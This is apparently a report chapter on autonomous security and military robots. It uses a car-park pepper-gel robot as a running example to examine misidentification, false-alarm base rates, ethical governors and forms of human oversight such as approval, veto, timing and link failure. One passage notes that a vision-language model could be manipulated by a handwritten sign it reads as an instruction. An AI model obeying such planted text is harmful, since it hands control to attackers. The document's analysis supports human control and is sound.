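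Those hours are useful only if the robot can recognise what it is watching for. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, describes an arsonist who replaces a building's fire extinguishers with printed pictures of them, so that a patrol robot reports nothing missing. Colledanchise tested this on Google's object-detection service, which labelled the printout a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. A tired guard might miss the switch too, but he would probably notice it up close, while the robot could repeat the mistake on every patrol.

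### Fewer defenders in danger

Bomb-disposal robots are the most concrete example of this gain. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy, cites news reports that the United States had sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that these had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs by 2007. Official figures were hard to find, and the bomb count doesn't show how many lives were saved. Still, somebody would otherwise have had to approach many of those bombs on foot. But soldiers steered these robots remotely, so their protection came from distance rather than automation.

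In July 2016, police in Dallas used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had killed five officers. Welinder, a lawyer who wrote about the case for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that robots could make deadly force less necessary, because a suspect who confronts a robot isn't threatening an officer's life. *Policing Police Robots*, a law review article, also raises the possibility that robots could reduce injuries to officers and suspects.

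A contributor to Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, agrees that an absent operator should feel less pressure to shoot first, but worries that police may keep using lethal force even when a robot would let them try tear gas or a stun grenade without endangering anyone else. These are all predictions about how officers will behave. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, wants police to stop using robots for any kind of force, partly because it thinks researchers still need to study how such robots affect people and their rights. A useful study would count injuries to suspects and bystanders as well as officers. If it counted only officers' injuries, the robots could look successful even if police were hurting more people.

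### Freedom from fear and anger

The ethical case for military robots rests mainly on their lack of fear and anger. In a paper for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin argues that robots may eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they need not protect themselves and have no emotions to impair their judgement. Lin and colleagues add that robots would not take revenge for dead friends. They think a robot only has to be morally better than the humans it replaces, not morally perfect.

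There is good evidence that soldiers fall short in how they treat non-combatants. Edwards cites a 2006 report from the office of the US Surgeon General, which surveyed soldiers and marines. Over 80% agreed that they had been trained in how to behave towards non-combatants, yet 17% thought they should treat all of them as insurgents. Only 40% of the marines and 55% of the soldiers said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The survey measured human attitudes in a war, so it doesn't show how a robot would perform, and an office security guard is under much less strain than a marine in Iraq.

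Arkin also hopes that robots can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He gives the example of the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

People can also make this kind of mistake when they are in no danger. In February 2010 a US helicopter attack killed 23 Afghan civilians after a drone crew inaccurately reported what the civilians were doing. Edwards thinks this may also have been scenario fulfilment, though the drone crew were safe, thousands of miles away. Software can make a similar mistake without any stress. If a designer trains it to label every scene "attack" or "no attack", it will give a stage rehearsal one of those labels unless the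 designer also lets it report uncertainty.

A robot without anger can still treat people unequally. *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (Asaro, 2016), a draft paper by a philosopher of technology, mentions automatic taps that fail to detect dark-skinned hands. Even a robot whose sensors worked equally well on everyone could patrol unfairly. If police send robots where they have made the most arrests, the robots will find more offences there, and the new arrests will seem to justify sending more robots.

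### One person, many robots

Military writers call this gain force multiplication, and in a security firm it means fewer guards. The size of the gain depends on how often each robot needs a person. If, for example, each robot raises two alerts an hour and a guard needs a minute to check each one, he spends ten minutes of every hour on alerts with 5 robots and the whole hour with 30. Alerts begin to overlap long before that, so a woman who needs help in the car park may have to wait while he checks an alert caused by a fox.

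The owner can then hire another guard, set the robots to raise fewer alerts, or let them act without a guard's decision. The last option costs the least in wages. Owners may therefore be under pressure to take people out of the decision to save money, even where a guard with fewer robots would have been quick enough.

Because attacks are rare, though, sites can share staff more easily. The company behind the Deltona drones can use its team in Austin to protect many schools without giving the drones any autonomy in the use of force, as long as two schools don't need the team at once.

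### What the robot has to work out

The robot's camera records only shapes and movements. Before the robot sprays a man, its software has to infer from them that an attack is under way or about to begin, that he is the attacker, and that nothing milder would stop him.

Recognising a weapon is the easiest part, and even that often goes wrong. Asaro expects software to be no better than people at telling toy guns from real ones. Toy guns in the United States must have orange tips, but owners can remove them. Police have shot people over toy guns in playgrounds and in the toy section of a Wal-Mart. Almost any object can also be used as a weapon. A crutch, a cane or an oxygen tank could injure somebody, but a robot that treated all of them as weapons would classify many disabled people as armed at all times.

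Friends who are play-fighting make many of the same movements as people fighting in earnest, but an onlooker can often tell the difference from their laughter, from blows that stop short, or from what happened a minute earlier. Colledanchise imagines a police drone searching an abandoned building where people are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. Its camera picks up a woman shooting at a man, and the drone mistakenly stuns her with a Taser, even though its weapon detector has worked about as well as anyone could expect.

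People misread such scenes as well. Colledanchise mentions a police officer who thought an autistic man was holding his therapist hostage. The officer fired at the man, who was holding a toy truck, and hit the therapist. Asaro recalls the trial of the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Expert witnesses went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle, while he lay on the ground, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. A designer who trains software on videos of violence has to decide whose interpretations count as correct. If the software learns to flag movements that police find threatening but the public doesn't, people won't know which movements will get them sprayed.

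The robot also has to work out who started a fight. A patrol robot will often arrive in the middle of one, when the person on top may be the victim. Better cameras help only if one was pointed at the people when the fight started. A person could question them both, or look for a torn bag and a dropped purse. A robot could do some of this too, but not in the second or two that are supposed to justify letting it act alone.

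If a robot orders someone to drop an object and the person obeys, that is good evidence that spraying them is unnecessary, but failure to obey is much weaker evidence that they are hostile. Police have shot deaf people for failing to follow spoken orders, including one who was trying to tell the officer that he was deaf. Someone who is having a seizure or a panic attack may not respond either, and someone in a delusional episode may take the order as part of the threat.

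Once people know how a robot reacts, they can also try to trick it. Colledanchise describes criminals who keep moving cardboard boxes into a delivery robot's path until it turns into an alley, where they steal it. This involves no hacking, so the robot's software has little to detect. An attacker could also stage a fight at one end of a car park to draw the patrol robot away from the other, or provoke someone into grabbing him in front of the camera so that the robot acts against that person.

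Schools already use software that looks for guns in camera footage, and in 2025 it both missed a real gun and raised a false alarm. In January, a gunman killed a student at a high school in Nashville, where the software failed to detect his gun because the cameras did not have a clear enough view of it. In October, armed police handcuffed a 16-year-old outside a high school near Baltimore after a system from the same company flagged his empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Two incidents can't give an error rate, but they show what the errors look like outside a laboratory. The boy near Baltimore was lucky that people with some judgement reached him before anything used force.

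A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and answers questions about them in ordinary language, could avoid some of a simple gun detector's mistakes by making better use of context. It might recognise that a gun is hanging on a toy-shop shelf, or that the two men in the car park are laughing. But it would not show what happened before the camera arrived, and its description of the scene can be fluent but wrong. Such models can also treat writing in a picture as an instruction, so an attacker could try to manipulate one with a handwritten sign.

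### Arkin's ethical governor

Suppose that the software has somehow described the scene correctly. The robot still needs a way to apply the rules to it. Arkin's best-known proposal is the "ethical governor", a program that sits between a military robot's ordinary control software and its weapon. It works roughly as follows:

1. The control software proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor turns the sensor data into statements, for example that the target is an enemy vehicle, or that it is next to a hospital.
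3. It compares these with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the shot would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It checks that a human commander has obliged the robot to attack such a target. Without that obligation, it blocks the shot even if nothing prohibits it.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. If every option would do too much harm, it blocks the shot.

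Arkin's team tried a prototype in simulated drone missions. In one, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks it from firing because the rules protect the site.

A civilian version might prohibit spraying anyone who holds no weapon, or who has let go and is moving away. The owner's standing instruction to defend people in the building would replace the commander's order. This design is attractive because the governor can only block force. It can restrain control software that is too aggressive, and a fault in the governor can't make the robot more violent than it would have been without one.

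The governor's weak point is step 2. If the software has labelled a phone as a knife, the governor will apply the right rules to a false statement and let the robot spray. A cemetery is marked on a map, but most of what matters in the car park isn't, and "he is about to stab her" is already a conclusion about what a stranger means to do.

In the paper for UNODA, Arkin acknowledges that ethical principles are usually abstract, that their conditions are open to interpretation, that the action they require can be unclear, and that they conflict in particular cases. "Use no more force than necessary" has the first three problems even when it doesn't conflict with another principle. In 2017, he thought that ethical software fit for the battlefield was likely "a decade or two away".

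The same approach has moved into health care. Arkin and his colleagues designed a governor for a small humanoid robot that uses rules from occupational therapy manuals to intervene when the relationship between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver starts to go wrong. This is a sensible place to try the approach, because a robot that misjudges the conversation only interrupts two people who were getting on fine.

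### Welsh's "reasonable person" tests

The law often has no exact rule for a situation, so courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. *Ethics and Security Automata* (Welsh, 2018) proposes testing machines against that standard. Welsh is a philosopher who used to work in software development, where programmers often write the tests first and then write code until it passes them. He applies this method to moral problems.

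*Exploratory moral code*, Welsh's (2019) doctoral thesis, sets out how the code reaches an answer. In the car park, the method would work roughly like this. The tester first describes a case, in which a man is about to stab a woman who has done nothing to him, and writes down the right answer, which is that the robot should spray him with gel. The program then needs a representation of what things are (a knife, two people), what causes what (the knife will wound her, the gel will blind him for a while) and which outcomes are bad.

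Next, the program works out which duties the facts trigger. Its duty to protect the woman clashes with its duty not to hurt the man, so it has to rank them. Welsh combines a rough measure of how much is at stake with six tiers of moral interest: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants. The tiers give some interests priority, so that many trivial wants can't outweigh somebody's basic need. Here, both people have a physical need at stake, but a stab wound is far worse than a few minutes of blindness, and the man created the danger. The program concludes that it should spray him, so it passes the test.

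The tester then changes one fact. For example, the woman is a robber and the man is trying to get his wallet back, or the knife is rubber, or the man has dropped the knife. If the program still sprays him, it fails. Changing the facts this way is the most useful part of the method, because anyone can inspect the cases and argue about the expected answers. A company that claims its robot acts reasonably would have to show which cases the robot has passed.

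A robot that passed them all would still not be a reasonable person. In an interview with Bartneck (2020), in *The Good Robot*, Welsh says the reasonable person sort of fills the gaps between statutes, and that reproducing this in AI would be "extraordinarily difficult". His programs must be given everything relevant about the situation in logical form, which he says is different from sending a robot into the open world, where new things happen. He compares the problem to finding longitude at sea, which people dismissed as hopeless in the 1720s and solved within decades, and guesses that machine ethics might need 40 or 50 years.

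Welsh made that guess in March 2020, thinking of concepts that researchers would have to define one by one. Language models learn something like everyday reasonableness from huge amounts of text, without anyone writing out the definitions, so parts of the problem may be solved much sooner. But nobody can read the steps such a model took to reach its answer, as they could with Welsh's code. His test cases could be used to check either kind of system.

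### Asaro's objections

Asaro doubts that a robot could meet the legal standard for police force, mainly because predicting what a person will do is different from predicting how an object will move. Given good measurements, a computer can calculate where a falling knife will land, but it can't calculate in the same way whether a man holding a knife will use it. Statistics may show that most people who raise a knife as he does go on to stab, but they describe a group, and he may be an exception.

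Human guards can't read minds either, though, and the law lets them act on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. So uncertainty alone can't rule out the robot. But a good police officer can revise an estimate of someone's intent by asking questions and watching how the person reacts. Asaro is right that this is a large part of police work, and a robot that makes a single judgement from a few seconds of video leaves it out.

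The robot's behaviour also affects the behaviour it has to predict. If it sounds its siren and rushes at a frightened man holding a knife, he may lash out, and its software will then record that he was dangerous all along. He might have put the knife down if the robot had approached more gently. Testing the software on recorded videos won't reveal this problem, because the people in the videos can't react to the robot.

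Asaro argues that better technology would make force against an attacker seldom necessary, because a robot that can model how a blow will land can probably also block it, grab the weapon or move the victim. This argument applies better to a strong, agile machine than to a wheeled patrol robot, which might predict a knife's path exactly but have no arm to stop it.

He thinks proportionality is harder for a machine to judge than necessity, because it requires comparing the values of outcomes as well as their probabilities. Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by making the comparison in advance, for instance by allowing the robot to use gel against a knife but never against a shove. This rule is crude but workable. It fails in cases such as a shove at the top of a concrete staircase, which can kill, but an owner might reasonably accept that failure because the alternative is a robot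 that sprays people for shoving.

He also insists that the robot must hold back if someone raises his hands and says "don't shoot", even though some people will use this to fool it. That risk is acceptable when only the robot's own safety is at stake. In the car park, the woman would be harmed by the mistake, so the robot should stop spraying but stay between her and the attacker.

Some of these objections are dated. Asaro wrote in 2016 that identifying intentional threats would be nearly impossible for current and foreseeable machines, and his example of good speech recognition was Apple's Siri. Recognising raised hands or a wheelchair is much easier now, but working out why one stranger is holding another by the arm has not become easy in the same way, because the image often doesn't show the reason.

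His point about appeals doesn't depend on the technology. A speed camera can't detect that a driver is taking a woman in labour to hospital. The driver can explain later and have the fine cancelled, but a shooting can't be undone.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. In an invented example, a company's patrol robots have 1,000,000 encounters with people, and 10 of these are real attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless encounters. It will flag about 10 real attacks and about 1,000 harmless encounters, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

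Reducing the false alarms helps, but it takes an enormous improvement before an alarm is even as likely as not to be right:

| Harmless encounters wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real attacks flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A seller could truthfully describe the detector in the first row as 99.9% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate, since it would miss only the 10 attacks. What the seller counts also matters. A camera that checks ten frames a second checks 864,000 a day, so an error rate of 0.1% per frame would produce hundreds of wrongly flagged frames daily, though many would belong to the same incident.

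The harm from false alarms depends on what the robot does next. If it alerts the guard, he looks at a screen unnecessarily 1,000 times in a million encounters, which is well worth it to catch 10 attacks. If it plays a recorded warning, it annoys 1,000 people. If it sprays at once, it hurts about 1,000 innocent people to stop at most 10 attacks, and some of those people will be children, asthmatics or drivers. A detector that is accurate enough for alerts and warnings can therefore be far too inaccurate to trigger the spray.

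A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it rejected 99% of them and kept 99% of the real ones, about 10 false alarms and 10 real ones would remain. This estimate holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A realistic rubber knife will fool a second camera for the same reason it fooled the first, and may fool a human reviewer too.

The robot could also wait for other evidence before it starts looking for attackers. Suppose that it is active only after somebody presses a panic button, and that 1 press in 10 is for a real attack. Out of 1,000 presses, the same detector would flag 99 of the 100 real attacks and about 1 of the 900 harmless cases, so nearly all of its flags would be correct. In practice, it would do worse, because after a false alarm the building is full of people running and shouting, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of people on an ordinary day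 may flag many more of them. The button still helps a great deal, which is a reason to be careful with any plan to let the robots watch for trouble all day and act on what they find.

### Why missiles are easier to recognise than attackers

An interceptor's task is easier than the car park robot's in several ways. Its radar measures speed, height and direction, and very few harmless objects fly low over the sea towards a warship at several hundred metres a second. The software doesn't have to infer intent. Once the missile is close, its path depends largely on physics, and Asaro thinks machines can make that kind of prediction well. The missile also has no rights, so destroying one that would have missed wrongs nobody.

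The crew further raise the chance that a target is a real attack by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic. A fast object heading for the ship is far more likely to be an attack in a war zone than near a civilian airport. The panic button has the same effect. Edwards quotes the argument that armies may lawfully use weapons that can't tell civilians from soldiers where there are no civilians, such as against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. A robot that protects people can't be limited to such places, because it has to work where the people are.

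These advantages help explain why automatic interceptors and other weapons that attack without direct human supervision are widespread. Arkin cites a count of at least 30 countries that have or are developing such weapons.

Interceptors still make mistakes. In 1991 the Phalanx gun on a US frigate fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse enemy radar, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, during an exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the US aircraft towing its target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Both guns were doing the simple task they were built for, with trained crews nearby.

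Systems that shoot down drones over a city fall between the ship and car park cases. A gun or net can bring down a small drone without being aimed at anyone. But the drone flies slowly and may belong to a hobbyist, a news crew or the police, and radar can't show which. The software or its operator therefore has to guess at a person's intentions again, and a drone shot down by mistake may fall on a crowd and injure the people the system was protecting.

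## What forms can human oversight take?

The car park robot's software will sometimes pick out the wrong person, so its owner needs people who can prevent the mistake or limit the damage. These may include an engineer who shortened the reach of the robot's spray a year earlier, a guard watching its video at the time, and a manager who reads the log the next morning and takes the robot out of service.

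### Remote operation and the three loops

In the earlier scene, one person grips another and raises an object that may be a knife. Under remote operation, the guard has been driving the robot around the car park, so he may have seen the two people meet, and his hands are already on the controls when he has to decide whether to spray. If he leaves his desk, the robot does nothing. The school drones at Deltona work this way at much higher speed.

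With a human in the loop, the robot patrols by itself but can spray only after the guard approves each use. When its software flags the raised object, it sends him live video with a label such as "possible knife", drives closer and aims. If nobody answers, the woman has to rely on the siren.

With a human on the loop, the guard gets the same video and label, along with a countdown. The robot will spray in, say, three seconds unless he stops it, even if he isn't watching.

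With the human out of the loop, the robot sprays whenever the scene meets conditions that people set beforehand. The guard may still be able to watch, but he has no button to press, so he can't affect what the robot does.

A guard in the loop and a guard on the loop do much the same work, and the main difference is what happens when they don't respond. The international relations scholar Enemark calls these "green-light" and "red-light" arrangements in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his 2023 submission to a UK parliamentary committee. In a green-light arrangement, the machine waits for a person's approval before acting, while in a red-light arrangement it acts unless a person stops it.

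The better default depends on how many alarms are real. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,000 false alarms and 10 real ones per million encounters. Suppose that the guard fails to answer 1 alert in 20, whether it is real or not, and judges the rest correctly. Over two million encounters, he would miss about 100 false alarms and 1 real one. A red-light robot would spray 100 innocent people in order to help one victim, while a green-light robot would spray none of them and leave that victim without the gel. If the robot looked for attackers only after somebody pressed a panic button, nearly all of the unanswered alarms would be real, and the red light would look much better. (The button doesn't help the robot tell the attacker from the victim, though.)

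Authors use the loop terms differently. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) counts only direct remote control as "in the loop" and puts both approval and veto under "on the loop". The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons roughly match the in-the-loop category and its "operator-supervised" weapons the on-the-loop category, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A buyer who hears any of these terms should ask what the robot does if no human responds.

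The same machine can also move between categories. Just Security describes the Altius drone, which its manufacturer, Anduril, markets as having an operator on the loop because it can carry out a whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. Enemark argues that human control is less meaningful if someone can hand it to the machine by flicking a switch. If the approval requirement is just a menu setting, the car park's owner may turn it off when a guard calls in sick. It would be harder to turn off if the spray valve couldn't open without a signal from the guard's console.

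### Before and after the event

Some military writers think the focus on loops is misplaced. A War on the Rocks commentary objects that the language implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons don't have, and prefers to emphasise the judgement of the people who authorise force before deployment. US policy has mostly taken this approach. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the policy's 2023 revision, notes that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Instead, anyone at the Pentagon who wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The revision added a working group to support these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

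Much of the oversight of a civilian robot can also happen before it is deployed. The designer chooses whether the robot has a spray and how far it reaches. Without a spray, the robot can't spray two friends who are play-fighting. Testers can hire actors to hug, argue, play-fight and wave umbrellas in front of the robot. The owner sets the operating limits, and a named manager authorises the robot for a specific site after seeing the test results. These people have weeks to think, and a mistake they rule out can't happen even if the guard is slow to react.

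A manager who authorises a robot in March can't judge an incident in October, because they don't know who will be involved or what those people will be doing. Boulanin and colleagues list opportunities for control from the first study of a weapon to the assessment of its effects, and argue that decisions at the earlier stages can't replace a judgement about the specific attack. This seems right when the possible target is a person.

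Human review after the event comes too late to help the person who was sprayed, but it can protect others later. Reviewers need a log with the video, the software's labels and version, and the time of every alert, approval, refusal and command. The log should include alerts that the guard rejected or never answered, because a reviewer who looked only at the sprayings would miss a night when the guard stopped the robot from spraying four innocent people.

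Somebody also needs the authority to withdraw the robot. A fault in one robot's software is probably present in every robot that runs the same version, whereas a guard's colleagues may still be reliable after he makes a bad decision. If one robot sprays an innocent person, a sensible rule would therefore immediately limit all of them to sounding alarms until a reviewer finds the cause. The owner should adopt such a rule before the first accident, when it is easier to agree to.

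### Three kinds of limit

In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues sort the limits on an autonomous weapon into controls on the weapon itself, on its surroundings, and on how people interact with it.

Controls on the weapon cover what it may target, where and for how long it may operate, how much harm it can do, and how it shuts down when something goes wrong. In the car park, they might let the robot spray gel only at people holding a weapon, limit it to one half-second burst, and disable the spray outside the building's boundary. A time limit would be especially useful because a patrol robot works all night, and the longer a weapon operates by itself, the more the scene around it can change. The robot could patrol for ten hours but have its spray enabled for only two minutes after somebody presses a panic button.

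Controls on the surroundings keep people out of danger or make the scene easier to interpret. Armies declare exclusion zones and put up barriers and warnings. A property owner can't exclude everyone from a place where a robot is meant to protect people, but he can lock the gates to non-tenants at night, light dark corners and put up signs. Boulanin and colleagues accept that such measures are hard to rely on in populated places.

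The controls on interaction let a person supervise the machine, intervene and switch it off. According to the report, most foreseeable uses will need all three kinds of control, and when one is weak the others have to be stricter. It says that when the targets are people, some form of human supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances, because whether someone is a lawful target can change from moment to moment, for example if a soldier surrenders or the man in the car park drops the knife.

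Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, raise a similar objection to what they call "boxed autonomy", in which people fix the targets, area and time in advance and the machine operates within those limits. This approach can suit targets that a commander has already located with confidence, but it works badly where civilians may enter the area after activation, as people often do in a car park.

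### Levels of supervision

Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, divides supervision into five levels:

1. A person thinks about the target before starting any attack.
2. The program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
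3. The program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. The program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal and thinks level 2 could be acceptable if people have the time and attention to consider each target. He rejects the other three. At level 3 he expects automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and he thinks the short time limit at level 4 would make it worse. He would therefore reject an ordinary human-in-the-loop robot, in which the software picks a target and the guard approves it. How often people actually approve a machine's mistakes is an empirical question, which this report covers with the evidence on human supervisors.

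A level 2 design could improve the guard's screen. The robot could outline both people in the same colour and ask which of them, if either, to spray, instead of outlining the man in red and asking for approval. The guard would then have to work out who is attacking whom, the judgement the software is most likely to get wrong. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top item on a ranked list, so the screen shouldn't rank the two. However, the guard would take longer to choose between them than to approve the robot's choice.

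Amoroso and Tamburrini are less strict. In 2019, they proposed if-then rules that match the level of supervision to the weapon's task and where it operates (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019). Their later paper makes levels 1 and 2 the default for every weapon and lets states agree on exceptions. They would accept level 4 only for defences against objects, such as missile interceptors, and suggest that level 3 might be enough for a sentry robot in a fully structured environment, where few unexpected things happen. An office car park is far less structured, so under their policy the robot would stay at level 1 or 2.

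Cooney and colleagues suggest borrowing the car industry's scale for automated driving, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard J3016, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). They would start protective robots at the lower levels and move up once the technology was mature enough.

The driving scale covers a whole activity, while Sharkey's covers only the choice of a target and the attack. A patrol robot that drove itself around all night would rank high on the driving scale, but if a guard had to start every use of force, it would be at level 1 on Sharkey's. A single number for the whole robot would hide this difference. The same number also means different things on the two scales. A level 3 car drives itself until it signals for a person to take over, whereas a level 3 weapon needs a person's approval for every attack.

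The driving scale is still useful because it covers what happens when the automation reaches its limits, which Sharkey's leaves out. At level 3, the driver has to take over, while at level 4 the car must be able to reach a safe state by itself, usually by stopping. A protective robot needs a plan for this too, but stopping isn't safe if an attacker is still holding the woman it is protecting.

### Does the person have time?

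Oversight during an attack works only if everything that has to happen fits into the time left before somebody gets hurt:

detection + alert + understanding + decision + transmission + action ≤ time left

Suppose, with invented figures, that a man with a knife is 9 metres from the woman and moving towards her at 3 metres a second. He will reach her in 3 seconds. The robot takes 0.5 seconds to detect him and 0.5 seconds to alert the guard. The guard takes 4 seconds to understand the picture and 1 second to decide. It takes another 0.5 seconds for the command to reach the robot and the gel to reach the man. The total is 6.5 seconds, so the gel arrives 3.5 seconds too late.

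The man covers 19.5 metres in 6.5 seconds, so the robot would have to flag him when he was almost 20 metres away. At that distance it may not be able to detect the knife, and most people who run through a car park are not attackers.

A veto would also come too late. Acting alone, the robot would need about 1 second to detect the man and hit him with gel, which leaves 2 seconds for a countdown. But the guard needs 5.5 seconds to receive the alert, understand it and decide, before his command even starts back to the robot. The robot nominally has a human on the loop, but in practice he is out of it. Waiting for his approval would leave the woman unprotected, but if he has only a veto, he can't stop the robot from spraying the man, even if the man was just carrying a phone.

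Understanding the situation takes most of the time. Boulanin and colleagues report that a machine can take from milliseconds to minutes to respond to a user's decision, so transmission could matter most on a bad connection. On a good network inside a building, the owner would gain more by halving the guard's 4 seconds than by making the radio instantaneous. The report cites research on human-robot interaction that recommends showing operators the wider context, indicating how accurate the information probably is, and not making them steer the machine while doing the main task. A guard who was already watching the right video might need no alert and only 1 second to understand it. That would cut the total to 3 seconds, which leaves no margin.

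Alternatively, the owner can give the guard more time. If a barrier held the man up for 5 seconds, he would take 8 seconds to reach the woman, and the guard's approval would arrive with 1.5 seconds left. A siren or the robot blocking his path might also slow him down. This is a good reason to spend money on doors and barriers before faster software.

Enemark mentions slowing a machine's processing so that it doesn't overwhelm the people supervising it. That makes sense when a delay does no harm, for instance when a man is sitting alone with a knife. During an attack, a delay harms the victim, so the robot should send its alert and sound its siren immediately, and wait only before it uses force.

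Averages can be misleading in this test. A guard who usually understands the picture in 4 seconds may need 12 when he is dealing with another alert, so if the owner plans around the average, the system will fail on busy nights. The 3-second deadline also simplifies real assaults, many of which continue after the first blow. Gel that arrives after 6.5 seconds is too late to prevent the first stab wound but may prevent later ones.

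### Matching the oversight to the harm

A robot doesn't need a person to approve every response. The less harm a response can do to an innocent person, the more safely the robot can start it alone. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons made distinctions of this kind. It allowed supervised machines to defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks but not to select people as targets, and it had a separate provision for using non-lethal measures, such as electronic attack, against objects. Enemark argues that standards should be stricter in policing than in war, because police have to protect everybody's life, including the suspect's. The same goes for a security robot in an office building, because its owner isn't fighting a war.

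One way to divide up the car park robot's responses is as follows.

| Response | Human role | Staff needed during the event | Use of the radio link | If the link fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siren, lights, barriers | Review afterwards | None | Calling for help only | Continues |
| Restraint, such as a net | Veto or quick release | A guard watching live | Video out, stop command back | No new restraint |
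| Pepper gel or electric shock | Approval of each use | A guard free to answer within seconds | Video out, approval back | No new force |
| Handover to remote operation | Steering and all decisions about force | A trained operator, with a backup | Continuous video and control | Force off, siren on, robot stays nearby |

The automatic responses are cheap and fast, and they keep working where there is no signal. They can still do some harm, because a barrier that keeps an attacker out can also lock a victim in with him. People should be able to open the barriers from the inside, and the barriers shouldn't block fire exits.

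Restraint is an intermediate case. A net can cause a bad fall or tangle the woman up with the man holding her, but the guard can undo it fairly soon. In the example with 3 seconds to spare, his veto would come too late to stop the net, but after about 6.5 seconds he could release an innocent man, who might be bruised. He can't undo gel sprayed in someone's face in the same way. A veto is therefore more defensible for restraint than for injurious force, provided that someone is actually watching and the net has a remote release.

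If the robot needs approval to use gel or shocks, it will sometimes fail to stop a stabbing it could have stopped. The owner should admit this to the people who use the car park. If he won't accept that risk, he has to either pay for a guard who watches live or let the robot spray without approval under very tight limits, and accept that it will hurt more innocent people.

The staff costs can be large. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who found that one person can't properly watch the machine, its surroundings and its target at the same time:

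people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

A payload is equipment that the vehicle carries, so one robot with one gel canister needs three people. Staffing all three posts around the clock takes about 13 employees working 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays, and no owner of an ordinary car park will pay for that. The formula makes most sense for robots that are in action at the same moment, so many sites could share one team, as the schools with drones do. Too many supervisors also cause trouble, because they spend their time coordinating with each other.

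### When the link fails

A robot can lose contact with the guard overseeing it if it drives behind a concrete pillar, the building's network crashes, or somebody jams the signal. The Pentagon's revised directive lists degraded communications and faulty human-machine interaction among the possible causes of failure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

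Armies often treat the loss of communications as a reason to give machines more autonomy. The War on the Rocks commentary argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. According to Just Security, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025 with drones that could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. A building's owner has much easier options, such as extra antennas and a second network, and should try those before letting a robot use force without supervision.

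The 2012 text of the Department of Defense directive has a useful rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. If communications fail, the weapon may not select and attack any target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. This is a little too permissive for a protective robot. If the guard approves spraying the man and the link then drops, the man may let go of the knife a second later, when the guard can no longer withdraw the approval. The approval should therefore expire after a second or two.

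If a robot can't use force once it loses contact with its human supervisor, an attacker has a reason to bring a jammer. Letting the robot use force on its own whenever it loses contact would be worse, since networks probably fail far more often than attackers jam them, and every failure would leave an armed robot unsupervised among ordinary tenants. A robot that has lost its link, even to a jammer, can still sound its siren, turn on its lights and put itself between two people.

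Standard fail-safes need some adaptation for robots that protect people. Boulanin and colleagues give stopping, self-destruction and returning to a set area as examples for weapons. A patrol robot that drove back to its charger would abandon the woman it was protecting, so only its spray should shut down. It should also show people nearby that nobody is watching, for example with a clearly labelled red lamp, so that they phone the police themselves. Cooney and colleagues mention a 2019 case in which a woman pressed the emergency button on a Knightscope robot to report a fight, but the button wasn't connected to the police department.

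### Handing over in the middle of an attack

In many designs, the robot handles routine work and passes control to a person when things get serious. Cooney and colleagues note that this has a problem familiar from partly automated cars, where someone who hasn't been driving or paying attention reacts more slowly in an emergency than someone who has. The guard in the timing example needed 5 seconds to understand the situation and decide what to do. If he also has to find the controls, work out which way the camera is facing and start steering, he will take longer.

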